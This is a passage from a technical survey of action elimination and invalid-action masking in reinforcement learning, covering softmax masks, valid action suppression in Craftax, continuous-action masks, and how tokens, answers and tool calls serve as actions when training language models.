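If an elimination signal replaces the bounds, it has to be accurate. Zahavy and colleagues added random errors to the signal in a grid task, and elimination lost its advantage only when the signal was almost completely random. But in that test, invalid actions still triggered the signal more often than valid ones. Consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose a door is locked 95% of the time and the game's description does not reveal when it is unlocked. The command "open door" then fails in 95% of trials, far above the threshold of 0.6, so the agent will eventually remove it, even if opening the door is the only way to finish the game.

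### Restoring actions

The simplest safeguard is to recalculate the available actions from current evidence instead of keeping a permanent list of removed ones. Even-Dar and colleagues do this at every step. In the earlier example, the agent removed the third action because it was worth at most 8 while the first was worth at least 9. If further trials lower the first action's minimum to 7.5, the third action becomes available again. AE-DQN also repeats its test whenever it chooses an action, so a command can return after the agent refits its linear models.

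Actions can also be removed temporarily in planning. *A Test for Nonoptimal Actions in Undiscounted Finite Markov Decision Chains* (1976) proposed a test that removes actions for one or more rounds of calculation, after which they may return. Removed actions stop returning as the calculation converges.

Recalculation helps only if new evidence arrives. In the example with A and B, B always earns 0.5, so the agent will never bring A back unless it deliberately tests A again. If it does so once every 1,000 steps, A needs roughly 15 more trials before its average can be expected to climb back above 0.5. The mistake then lasts about 15,000 steps and loses about 1,500 in reward, instead of 100,000 over a million steps. If A is instead inferior by 0.1, the tests reduce reward by only about 100 over a million steps.

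Another approach is to allow the best action to be removed but limit the resulting loss. *Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers agents whose linear model of the environment is slightly wrong. It proves that, with high probability, elimination leaves at least one nearly optimal action in each state, and that the possible loss grows with the error in the model.

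If the agent regularly retests removed actions, elimination is only a soft restriction, so retesting is unsuitable for catastrophic actions. Elimination based on confidence bounds is also unsuitable for them, even without retests, because the agent has to try an action repeatedly before it has enough evidence to remove it.

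## Masking actions that are invalid in the current state

The rules of a task make many actions invalid in some states, so an agent can exclude them there without the evidence it would need to eliminate an inferior action. A player cannot open a door where there is none, and a factory cannot start a job on a broken machine. A mask gives these actions probability zero in those states and makes them available again once they become valid.

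An action is invalid if it cannot have its intended effect because something it requires is missing. An inferior action works but leads to less reward than another, and a dangerous action works but does harm. In a survival game, making a pickaxe without any wood is invalid, walking away from a nearby tree when the agent needs wood is inferior, and stepping into lava is dangerous. Masking an invalid action causes no pruning error if the action does nothing and the agent can still choose to wait. Masking an action that seems inferior may cause a pruning error if the designer is wrong. Masking dangerous actions protects the agent only from the dangers that the masking rule covers.

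Researchers do not always distinguish actions whose requirements are unmet from actions that are unsafe. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) call an action valid only if its requirements are met and it is safe. Their masks therefore also keep the agent out of lava, which makes some of their comparisons harder to interpret.

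### Masks in a softmax policy

Let m(a) be 1 if action a is available in the current state and 0 if it is not. The masked softmax policy is

π(a) = m(a) e^h(a) / Σ m(b) e^h(b)

where the sum covers all actions b. Four actions with equal preferences have a probability of 0.25 each. If the mask removes two of them, the other two have a probability of one half each. When preferences are unequal, the remaining actions keep their ratios to each other.

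Programs usually replace the preference of a masked action with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000. The exponential of this number is too small for a computer to represent, so the computer rounds it to zero.

The mask also changes what the agent learns from each trial. In the earlier REINFORCE example, with a step size of 0.4, a return of 1 and no baseline, the preference for the chosen action rises by 0.3 without a mask, and the preferences for the other three fall by 0.1 each. If two of those three are masked, the preference for the chosen action rises by 0.2, the preference for the remaining alternative falls by 0.2, and the preferences for the masked actions don't change.

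Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, prove that masking invalid actions still produces a correct policy gradient. The policy gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to be a differentiable function of the policy's parameters. In any given state, a mask either leaves a preference unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The update is therefore the gradient of the masked policy, which is the policy the agent actually follows. The proof treats the mask as a fixed function of the state. It does not show that the masked policy learns faster or that the mask excludes the right actions.

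The update has to use the masked probabilities too, just as a restriction in Q-learning has to apply to the maximum in the update as well as to the agent's choice. Huang and Ontañón also tested a version that chose actions with the mask but calculated updates without it. It often did well, but its policy changed much more from one update to the next. On their largest map, it took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking.

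### Masks compared with penalties

The usual alternative to masking is to leave invalid actions available and penalize the agent for choosing them. Huang and Ontañón compared the two approaches in µRTS, a simple strategy game in which a worker had to collect resources and bring them to a base. For each command, the agent first picked a cell on the map, and the command was invalid unless that cell contained one of the agent's idle units. Usually only two cells did, regardless of map size, so larger maps had a higher share of invalid choices.

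The researchers trained PPO agents for 500,000 steps, either with a mask or with a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. A return of 40 counted as solving the task. The table shows average returns over four runs, and each row's penalty result comes from the best of the four penalties. The last column is for agents that trained with a mask and then played without it.

| Map | Chance that a random cell is valid | Mask | Best penalty | Mask removed after training |
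|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.0% | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map, where the return depended on the size of the penalty. Agents reached a return of 40 with a penalty of 0.01, 30 with a penalty of 0.1 and zero with a penalty of 1. On the 10 × 10 map, agents with a penalty learned to stop picking invalid cells but still collected almost nothing. A penalty discourages invalid actions, but an agent can avoid all of them without ever finding a useful one. With a mask, agents found their first reward on this map after 0.05% of training, compared with 1.6% to 3.4% without one.

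The mask in this experiment covered which unit to command and which to attack, but the agent could still choose an impossible direction or product. Even a partial mask can therefore be very useful if it covers the choices with the most invalid options.

### How training suppresses actions the agent will need

Agents learn slowly without a mask partly because they waste trials on invalid actions. Zabounidis and colleagues identify another reason, which they call valid action suppression. An agent that tries an action in a state where it is invalid learns to avoid that action there. Because the network shares weights between states, the action also becomes less likely in states the agent has not reached yet, including those where it is essential.

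Suppose a building has corridors and one staircase, and the network represents each state with two features. The first equals 1 everywhere indoors, and the second equals 1 only on the staircase. The preference for "descend" is a weighted sum of the two. "Descend" does nothing in the corridors, so training lowers its weight on the indoor feature. That weight also applies on the staircase, so the preference falls there by the same amount, even though the agent has never been there.

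The theorem concerns an unvisited state s* in which action a is valid. All n actions start with equal probability there. Let K be the total amount by which updates in visited states have lowered the preference for a in s*. Then

π(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

With 43 actions, the probability starts at 0.023 and is below 0.0001 once K reaches 5.5. The proof uses the fact that policy gradient updates to a softmax policy add up to zero across the actions. The sum of the exponentials therefore never falls below n, which gives the bound.

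Two conditions must hold until the agent reaches s*. In every state it visits, a must be invalid and worth strictly less than the best valid action. The features of s* must also overlap with those of the visited states, weighted by how strongly each state pushes a down. In the example, the indoor feature provides this overlap. If the staircase had only its own feature, what happened in the corridors would not affect it.

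The theorem assumes fixed features, but a deep network changes its features as it learns. Zabounidis and colleagues found that, in the last shared layer, the features of states where an action was valid stayed positively correlated with the features of states where it was invalid. This makes the overlap condition plausible for deep networks, but the proof still covers only fixed features.

The bound is exponential in K, which need not grow in proportion to the number of updates. In the theorem, the size of each update is proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states, so K grows more slowly as the action becomes rarer. The researchers describe the decay as exponential in the number of updates, which would require the updates not to shrink in size this way.

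A common way to keep action probabilities from falling close to zero is to reward the agent for a varied policy. In the first version of their paper, Zabounidis and colleagues derive a minimum probability from such a bonus, but this minimum can be extremely small. With rewards of at most 1, a bonus weight of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is e^(−10,000). In the conference version, they point out that the bonus does not directly update the policy in states the agent has not visited. Even in visited states, it counteracts suppression only once the action has become sufficiently unlikely.

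### Suppression in Craftax

The main test was Craftax, a survival game with nine floors and 43 actions, of which usually only five to eight are valid. The agent can use "descend" only when it is standing on a ladder and has killed eight monsters on that floor. An invalid action does nothing and earns no reward, so the agent loses only time.

Zabounidis and colleagues tracked the probability of "descend" in states where it was valid. Without a mask, the probability fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, it was between about 0.5 and 1. They also report that unmasked agents chose valid actions in fewer than 15% of early steps, but this is weaker evidence of suppression because only 12% to 19% of actions are valid in a typical state, so choosing at random would give a similar rate.

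The effect on final performance was much smaller. After a billion steps, the largest network averaged a return of 45.6 with a mask and 43.9 without one. On Craftax-Classic, a simpler version of the game with 17 actions and one floor, the same architecture gained nothing from the mask, scoring 18.9 with it and 19.2 without. Two smaller networks did slightly better there with a mask.

Once unmasked agents had reached enough ladders, they relearned the "descend" action. In a variant that also learned to predict which actions were valid, the probability of "descend" recovered to above 0.1 after about 150 million frames, and the agents caught up with the masked ones by 400 million. Suppression therefore seems mainly to delay learning, which matters more when training is short. In a corridor task from the dungeon game MiniHack, agents with a recurrent network, which has a memory, first reached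 the maximum return after 16% of training with a mask and 29% without.

Even the small difference in Craftax may not come entirely from suppression, because the mask also kept the agent out of lava. A cleaner comparison would let both agents enter lava and mask only the actions that do nothing.

### What an agent with a mask fails to learn

When the researchers removed the masks after training, the return in Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Each achievement adds at least 1 to the return and each lost point of health subtracts 0.1, so these agents lost health and achieved almost nothing.

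A masked action gets no updates in the states where it is invalid, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid it there. For example, "descend" gets updates only on ladders, where it is often the right choice. These updates raise the agent's preference for "descend" on ladders and, through shared features, in other states too. In one comparison, the policy without its mask would have chosen "descend" with a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid. During training, the mask kept this preference from showing in the agent's behavior. Similarly, an agent that could never step into lava could not learn that lava is harmful.

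When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask in µRTS, the agents' performance fell much less than in Craftax. On the largest map, they picked an invalid cell about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps but still earned about 17 points. One likely reason is that wasted steps did little harm beyond using up time, since the enemy units stood still, whereas in Craftax monsters and hunger can kill an agent that keeps doing nothing.

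To make agents less dependent on masks, Zabounidis and colleagues added outputs that predict whether each action is valid. During training, the mask still restricts the agent's choices, and the true validity rule provides the labels for the predictions. After training, the predictions replace the mask, and an action is available if its predicted probability of being valid is above 0.5. The training gives more weight to prediction mistakes that would change the policy most. With this weighting, the largest network scored 43.2 using predicted masks, compared with 21.2 with a standard method that focuses on difficult examples regardless of their effect on the policy.

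The table shows average returns in Craftax over four runs.

| Network | Trained without a mask | Trained and tested with a mask | Mask removed | Predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 26.9 | 30.4 | −0.9 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | −0.9 | 36.4 |
| Largest (hybrid) | 43.9 | 45.6 | −0.9 | 43.2 |

Predicted masks restored most of the performance, but in two of the three networks the result was no better than training without a mask from the start. The largest network, when trained to predict validity, scored 48.8 with the true mask at test time and 5.6 points lower with predicted masks. The predictions were about 99% accurate, but each state requires 43 of them, so if errors were independent, about one state in three would have at least one error. Errors on movement directions hardly matter, but an error on "descend" can keep the agent on the same floor.

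*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) raises the same problem for agents that assign jobs to machines in a factory. It uses an ordinary mask for machine breakdowns, which the agent cannot foresee. For the factory's fixed rules, it tests updates that lower the preferences for invalid actions, so that the agent learns the rules itself. If the network shares weights between states, however, such updates could also suppress these actions in states where they are valid, which masks prevent. Separate outputs for validity avoid this risk because they don't change the preferences.

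### When the rule is wrong or unknown

A masking rule that misses an invalid action wastes some of the agent's steps, but one that excludes a valid action can permanently reduce the agent's performance. Suppose a programmer mistakenly sets the number of monsters required before the agent may use "descend" to 80 instead of 8. An agent with this mask would probably never leave the first floor, however long it trained. With a small penalty instead of a mask, it could still try the action, find that it works and learn that the reward outweighs the penalty. Designers who are unsure of a rule should therefore mask an action only where it is clearly invalid.

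Sometimes nobody can specify in advance which actions are invalid. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) gives the example of designing a building, where each action refines the design and checking whether the result is permissible may take extensive simulation. The agent then has to learn the mask by trying actions. Penalties are a poor way to do this because they mix information about validity with information about reward. Rewards can be noisy, so the agent has to average many of them, whereas in the paper's model a single attempt shows whether an action is valid in a given state.

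In their model, an invalid action ends the useful part of the episode, and all later rewards are zero. Each pair of state and action has d known features, and a weighted sum of these determines whether the action is valid. The agent does not know the weights, but each attempt reveals the exact sum. After at most d attempts with independent features, it can work out every sum it needs. If an episode has H steps with rewards of at most 1, learning the mask therefore costs at most

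d × H

in total, however long training lasts. With 20 features and 50 steps, the limit is 1,000. In the worst case, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below about a quarter of this.

The algorithm that achieves this limit keeps every set of weights that fits its observations and acts on the most favourable one, which can lose more reward than necessary. Suppose that several untried actions in the first room might each be worth 50, while a safe corridor is worth 49 and leads to a room where the agent can test the same actions. The optimistic algorithm always tests them in the first room, where each mistake forfeits the whole episode's reward. An agent that plans its exploration takes the corridor and tests them on the last step, where a mistake loses at most one step's reward. In the paper's example, this reduces the total loss from roughly the product of d and H to roughly their sum.

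Observing an exact sum is much more informative than a reply that an action failed, so real problems will usually take more attempts.

### Masks for continuous actions

A softmax mask needs a list of actions, so SB3 Contrib's *Maskable PPO*, a standard implementation, supports discrete actions but not continuous ones. If a robot's commands can take any value in a range, the designer has to specify an allowed region and keep the policy's actions inside it. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of doing this for convex regions, which have no dents or holes.

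The ray mask shrinks the distance between the chosen action and the centre of the allowed region, along the line through both, so that every possible action on that line fits inside the region. Suppose commands range from −1 to 1 but only those from −0.2 to 0.6 are allowed, so the centre is 0.2. A command of 0.8 is 0.6 above the centre. The allowed range above the centre is half as long as the full one (0.4 instead of 0.8), so the mask halves the distance and sends 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 to the robot. The policy gradient keeps its usual form, so a programmer can add this mask without changing the learning algorithm.

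The generator mask represents the region as a centre plus a sum of line segments. The policy outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each segment, and every combination gives an allowed action. A hexagon, for example, needs three segments.

The distributional mask is the closest to a softmax mask. It sets the probability density to zero outside the allowed region and rescales the rest. When actions have several dimensions, the agent needs a slow random walk to sample from the resulting distribution. The exact gradient was also impractical to calculate, so the researchers left out one of its terms.

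The masks were tested on four tasks, which were reaching a goal around an obstacle, stabilizing a drone in two dimensions, stabilizing one in three dimensions, and walking on two legs with a limit on total power. In the first three tasks, the allowed regions contained only safe actions, so the masks excluded dangerous actions rather than invalid ones. The table gives average returns after training. "Random replacement" is a comparison method that swaps any forbidden action for a random allowed one.

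| | Goal | Drone, 2D | Drone, 3D | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions allowed | 70% | 28% | 25% | about 8% |
| No mask | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

All the masks beat training without one, but in the drone tasks random replacement did about as well as the masks. The walking agent scored so low without a mask because every episode ended as soon as it exceeded the power limit. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, an ordinary agent scored 2,178, slightly more than with the ray mask, but only 0.05% of its actions were within the limit. The mask is therefore useful here only because the agent has to stay within the limit.

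Masks also increased computing time. In the goal task, training took about 3 minutes without a mask and 42 minutes with the generator mask, mostly because the program had to calculate the allowed region in every state. In the walking task, training with the distributional mask would have taken about 60 hours instead of 21 minutes, so the researchers left it out. Whether a mask saves time overall depends on how long trials take compared with calculating the region.

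### Masks that fade during training

A designer who does not fully trust a mask can relax it during training. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests this in Craftax-Classic. A language model wrote a program that suggests goals, such as mining iron, and chose the actions relevant to each goal. For mining iron, these are the four moves and a general "do" action. The mask hides actions that are irrelevant to all current goals. These actions may be valid, so the mask depends on the language model's choices instead of the game's rules.

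A coefficient ξ gives the probability that an action hidden by the mask is available anyway. It starts at 1, so the mask has no effect. It falls to 0 by 40% of training, when the mask blocks every hidden action, then rises back to 1 by 80% and stays there. At 20% and 60% of training, each hidden action is available half the time. Unlike the agents with growing action sets, this agent starts with the full set, and it also finishes with it.

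The table shows average scores over five runs. The score combines the success rates for 22 achievements, and higher is better.

| Training steps | No mask | Fixed mask | Fading mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 30.9 | 34.2 | 33.8 |
| 10 million | 40.0 | 38.5 | 43.9 |

The fixed mask outperformed no mask at 5 million steps by about twice the variation between runs, but was slightly behind at 10 million, by less than that variation. This fits the trade-off between learning error and pruning error. The fading mask's lead over both at 10 million steps is clearer.

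The schedule also mattered. When Qi and colleagues started with a strict mask and relaxed it steadily, the agent progressed faster early on but later succeeded less often at the hardest achievements. When they relaxed the mask exponentially, the agent never collected a diamond, the hardest achievement, within 10 million steps. The best schedule also left the last fifth of training unmasked, which gave the agent time to adapt its policy to the full action set before deployment.

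## Language models: words and tools as actions

In the fading-mask experiment, a language model chose which actions another agent could use. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, where it is less obvious what counts as an action. An action can be a single word, a whole answer or the use of a tool, and this choice determines what it means to add or remove one.

### Three units of action

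A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to treat this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer, and developers nearly always set γ to 1. The Llama 3 language models have about 128,000 possible tokens at every step, which allows about 10⁵¹ different ten-token texts.

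Other methods treat the whole answer as one action. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy gradient method, samples a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about which answer is better.

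The third unit is a tool call, such as a web search. The model usually writes the call as ordinary tokens in a fixed format. A program outside the model recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the text.

| One action is | Number of actions | How to remove one | How to add one |
|---|---|---|---|
| a token | about 128,000 | set its probability to zero | give the network a new output |
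| an answer | too many to list | reject or penalise it once written | usually unnecessary, since the model can already write any text |
| a tool call | tools × possible inputs | disconnect the tool | connect the tool and describe it in the prompt |

Whether the action set has changed can depend on what counts as a single action. Suppose a developer connects a calculator to a model that could already write the text of a calculator call. This adds an action if each tool counts as one. If each token counts as an action instead, the action set is the same and the environment has changed, because writing the call now runs the calculator.

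A model without the token "delete" can usually still spell the word from smaller tokens, so removing a token often has limited effect. Yang and colleagues describe a stricter method called constrained decoding, which masks every token that would break a required format or lead to a nonexistent tool name. This guarantees a well-formed call, but the model can still give a permitted tool a harmful input.

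### Expert text as a way of pruning

Nobody could decide by hand which of 128,000 tokens to remove in each state. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper split an agent's loss into pruning error and learning error, argue that training on expert text can make these choices. They study mid-training, a stage between a model's general training and reinforcement learning in which it learns to predict text or code written by experts.

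Their first theorem concerns the number of expert demonstrations needed. Let |A| be the number of possible actions and K the smallest number of actions that keeps the pruning error at or below ε in every task. Rewards are between 0 and 1. If the number of demonstrations is of the order of

K ln(|A|/δ) / σ

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average pruning error of the remaining set is at most

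ε(1 − σ) + σ/(1 − γ)

Here σ is the share of tasks in which the remaining actions may fall short by more than ε. In those tasks, the loss can reach its maximum, 1/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1, σ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is about 1.1, compared with a maximum loss of 100.

The number of demonstrations depends mainly on K. If δ = 0.05 and a model needs 1,000 of 128,000 tokens, the formula gives about 1.5 million demonstrations, ignoring a constant factor. If the model instead needs 50 of 1,000 larger actions, the formula gives about 50,000.

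The second theorem is about learning after pruning. It concerns policy iteration, an algorithm that calculates the exact value of its current policy, switches to the best-looking action in every state and repeats. If B is the set of remaining actions, the number of rounds needed to find the best policy grows at most as

|S| (|B| − 1) / (1 − γ̄)

apart from a logarithmic factor. If an action lasts τ steps, γ̄ is the largest average of γ^τ for any state and action. With γ = 0.99 and actions that last one token, 1/(1 − γ̄) is 100. If each action lasts ten tokens, it is about 10.5. Both theorems therefore favour larger actions, such as "start a breadth-first search", over single tokens.

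Neither theorem describes how developers train language models. The proof of the first rules out a whole set of actions once a demonstration comes from a task in which that set falls short. This would require knowing the best value each set allows, which cannot be determined from a demonstration. Next-token prediction only raises the probability of what the expert wrote. The second theorem assumes exact values for every state, but a language model has a different state for every possible text. With the usual γ of 1, both limits are infinite for single tokens.

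The theorems motivated a practical algorithm, Reasoning as Action Abstractions (RA3). Zhang and colleagues tested it on Python code, where each line counts as a basic action. Before each line, the model can write a short comment that describes what comes next. In the reinforcement learning step, the model's reward is the log-probability it assigns to the expert's next lines, minus 0.05 for each comment. A comment therefore increases the reward only if it makes the expert's code at least about 5% more probable. The researchers then insert the model's comments into the expert code, train the model to predict the commented code, and repeat both steps.

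The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt in four coding tests, before any further reinforcement learning.

| Model | Before mid-training | Next-token prediction | RA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 23.3 | 25.3 | 29.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 37.9 | 41.7 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 41.0 | 47.7 | 48.9 |

On average, models trained with RA3 scored about 8 points higher than the original models and 4 points higher than models trained with next-token prediction. For the largest model, the gain over next-token prediction was only 1.2 points, so these results give little reason to expect a large benefit for larger models. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO, using two or three runs per model. Those that had started with RA3 learned faster and reached higher scores.

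When the penalty was very small, the model wrote a comment before almost every line, which gave no advantage over next-token prediction. When the penalty was 0.2, the model stopped writing comments, so RA3 became the same as next-token prediction.

Probably none of this is pruning, because the model keeps its full vocabulary and mid-training is only a soft restriction. Strictly speaking, the pruning error is zero, and any good answer the model fails to find adds to the learning error. RA3's gains could also arise simply because a comment about the next few lines makes them easier to write.

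A very unlikely action can be almost as hard to find as a missing one. If mid-training leaves a necessary step with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and answers are sampled in groups of eight, the step will appear in about one group in 1,250. If it does appear and leads to the only correct answer in its group, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the step becomes more likely. A pruned action can't be reinforced this way because it is never sampled.

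### A list of moves that shrinks

In some tasks, a developer can list every action. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used chess to test Verbalized Action Masking, which writes the allowed moves into the prompt. Unlike the softmax masks described earlier, this method doesn't change the model's token probabilities, so the model can still name a move that is not on the list. If it does, it receives a fixed penalty and the attempt ends.

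The method is meant to stop the model from repeatedly choosing the same few moves. For each training position, the model first sees all legal moves and gives eight answers. If none of them is the best move according to Stockfish, a strong chess program, the researchers remove the moves the model chose from the list and ask for eight more answers. They repeat this for up to four rounds, then update the model with GRPO on all the groups of eight answers.

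Suppose a model chooses among three legal moves with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the 1% move is the best. That move has only a 21% chance of appearing at least once in 24 ordinary answers. With the shrinking list, each round in which the model doesn't choose the best move removes at least one of the other two, so a model that obeys the list must choose the best move by the third round.

This differs from elimination because the method removes any move the model has tried, even a good one. All legal moves return the next time the position comes up. The prompt always describes the list as a selection of often promising moves, which is misleading in later rounds, when the list contains only the moves the model has not yet chosen.

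The researchers trained two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 100,000 positions. Each move's reward was Stockfish's estimated probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw. Before training, only about 6% of the smaller model's answers and 9% of the larger one's matched the solution in the dataset. On 10,000 new puzzles, both models solved more when trained with the shrinking list than when trained with GRPO alone on the same positions and with the same number of sampled answers. The smaller model trained with the shrinking list also solved more puzzles than the larger model trained without it.

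The puzzle result is fairly good evidence for the method, although the method's prompt also contained more chess advice than the prompt for ordinary GRPO. The evidence from full games is weaker. Models trained with the shrinking list made smaller mistakes on average against Stockfish, but they had trained on positions from games against Stockfish, and the paper lists no such opponent in its settings for ordinary GRPO. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the two sources of positions, training on games led to better play in full games, while training on the fixed dataset led to better puzzle results. Part of the advantage in full games may therefore come from the training positions.

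The method also needs a complete list of actions and a reliable score for each. Chess has both, but most language model tasks do not.

### How many trials it takes to find the useful tools

Tools are easier to list than possible answers, but there may be thousands of tools. *SING* (2026) points out that most methods for teaching tool use assume the agent already has the relevant tools, while real collections are large and keep changing. If only a few tools matter, it would help to find them early and ignore the rest.

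Majumdar (2026), in *Greedy Is Enough*, analyses how much data this takes. There are M tools, of which only k affect the reward. A list of d numbers z describes the situation, and using tool a gives a reward of

r = w_a · z + noise

where w_a is a list of weights, all zero for irrelevant tools. The algorithm starts with an empty set. In each round, it adds the tool whose recorded uses best match the part of the reward that the chosen tools do not yet explain. It then recalculates the weights, and it stops after k rounds.

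Under several further conditions, the algorithm finds exactly the right tools with high probability from a number of samples that grows as

k d ln M

With 10,000 tools, 10 relevant ones and d = 20, this is about 1,800 samples if the constant factor is 1. Doubling the number of tools adds only about 140 samples.

But the theorem also requires each relevant tool to appear in the data about d ln M times, or 184 times in this example. Ten relevant tools together need 1,840 uses, so nearly all the samples would have to involve them. An agent that does not know which tools matter and tries all 10,000 equally often would need about 1.8 million samples. The number of samples needed therefore grows logarithmically with the number of tools only if the data already concentrates on the relevant ones.

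Another theorem in the paper supports this reading. It covers a family of problems in which exactly one tool is useful, and it shows that the number of samples must grow in proportion to M/Δ², where Δ is that tool's advantage. Finding a useful tool can therefore take many samples even when all the others are irrelevant, although Majumdar presents the theorem as proof that learning takes many samples unless few tools matter.

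The paper's most practical result concerns rarely used tools. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the question is whether a tool has an effect of size b or none at all. After n uses, no method can guarantee a correct answer with a probability above

1/2 + (b/4)√n

For b = 0.1, this is 58% after ten uses and 75% after 100. A developer who removes tools because they have rarely helped may therefore remove one that matters in an uncommon emergency.

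The analysis is purely theoretical and covers only immediate rewards. If a search tool is useful only when the agent opens one of the results afterwards, its own reward may be zero, in which case the algorithm will ignore it. A harmful tool counts as relevant because it changes the reward, so the tools the algorithm finds are not necessarily safe.

### New outputs for tools

A developer can also give the network new outputs for its tools. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added one output for entering each tool and others for using it. With a calculator, the model writes ordinary text until it chooses "calculate". A mask then limits it to the calculator's buttons until it presses "=". The result then appears in the text, and the model can use its full vocabulary again. The total action set is therefore larger, but very few actions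 are available while the model is using a tool.

Yue and colleagues initialize each new output's weights by copying them from the token that describes the action. If the model would write the word "calculate" with a probability of 2%, it starts out choosing the calculator with a probability of almost 2%. This resembles the parent values in Farquhar and colleagues' method. Without these starting values, the model almost never used the calculator and settled on solving problems in words.

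The training method, EARL, also makes the model try its tools. For each sampled answer, it picks a point where the model was fairly likely to write "calculate", forces the model to enter the calculator there, and lets it continue. If none of the ordinary answers earned a reward, the update uses the difference in reward between the forced version and the original. For example, a forced version that earns 1 when its original earned 0 gets an advantage of 1. Once some ordinary answers earn a reward, EARL returns to the usual comparison within the group.

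The researchers tested Qwen 2.5 models on four kinds of arithmetic problem. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 71.7% of problems on average with EARL, compared with 60.9% with the best method in the main comparison that wrote calculator calls as text. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 78.7%, compared with 68.2%. Most of the gain came from two of the four tasks, and EARL did slightly worse than the best alternative on plain arithmetic at both sizes. It did especially well on Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers to reach a target and can change its plan after each result.

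A separate Countdown experiment shows how much each part of the method contributed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| | Ordinary GRPO | With forced tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Calls written as text | 58.2 | 67.2 |
| New outputs | 75.1 | 80.1 |

The new outputs added 17 points under ordinary GRPO and 13 with forced tool use. Both kinds of model could already use a calculator, so the new outputs mainly made calculator use easier to learn. The gain is best seen as a smaller learning error.

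The comparison depends on how the text-based models write their calls. A small format change raised the average score of the 3-billion-parameter text-based model with forced tool use from 59.5% to 64.6%, which reduces EARL's lead from about 11 points to 7. Yue and colleagues tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters. Larger models may gain less from EARL if they already have little trouble writing calls as text.

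In a second task, the model sorted hidden numbers by comparing and swapping them. EARL learned to sort four numbers without error after about 70 training steps. On average, it used the fewest possible swaps and 5.7 comparisons, compared with a theoretical minimum of 4.7. With five numbers, it still made mistakes, but its success rate was over 10 percentage points higher than that of the best text-based method.

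### Introducing tools in stages

EARL gives the model all its new actions at once, but some methods from 2026 gradually introduce tools or the freedom to choose among them. *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection* (2026) describes a model with 22 tools for finding signs of manipulation in images. After supervised training, the model often picked poor tools, whose results misled it. Early in reinforcement learning, the system therefore replaces many of the model's choices with better ones.

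A number λ between 0 and 1 controls these replacements. When λ is at least 0.7, the system substitutes one of the best tools for the task. When λ is between 0.3 and 0.7, it substitutes one ranked fourth to seventh, and below 0.3 it keeps the model's choice. λ falls during training, and the model gradually gets to use all 22 tools. The system also rewrites the tool's name in the model's text, so the model is rewarded for the better choice as if that choice were its own.

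This works much like a growing action set, except that the model can name any tool from the start and only the effect of its choice is restricted. The model's accuracy in choosing tools rose from 41.8% to 72.0%, but this comparison does not separate the effect of the replacements from that of further training. The method also requires someone to rank the tools beforehand. If the ranking is wrong, the model learns the wrong preferences and has to unlearn them later.

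*Continual Tool-Space Extension Learning for Multimodal Agents* (2026) deals with tools that arrive one after another. For each new tool, the model first learns from verified examples of its use, then uses reinforcement learning to practise when and how to use it. The main risk is that training on a new tool changes how the model chooses among the old ones.

To prevent this, the method identifies the directions of change in the model's weights that most affect its choice of each tool, and blocks later updates along them. For example, if the choice of an old tool depends on the sum of two weights, training on a new tool must keep that sum fixed, so it can raise one weight only by lowering the other by the same amount. AACL, the earlier method for changing action sets, penalises changes to important weights but doesn't rule them out.

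Every new tool adds protected directions, leaving fewer in which the model can learn the next one. In the example, protecting the difference between the two weights as well as their sum would fix both weights. A model with millions of adjustable weights has far more directions available, but a long enough series of tools could still use them up.

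## Blocking dangerous actions during training

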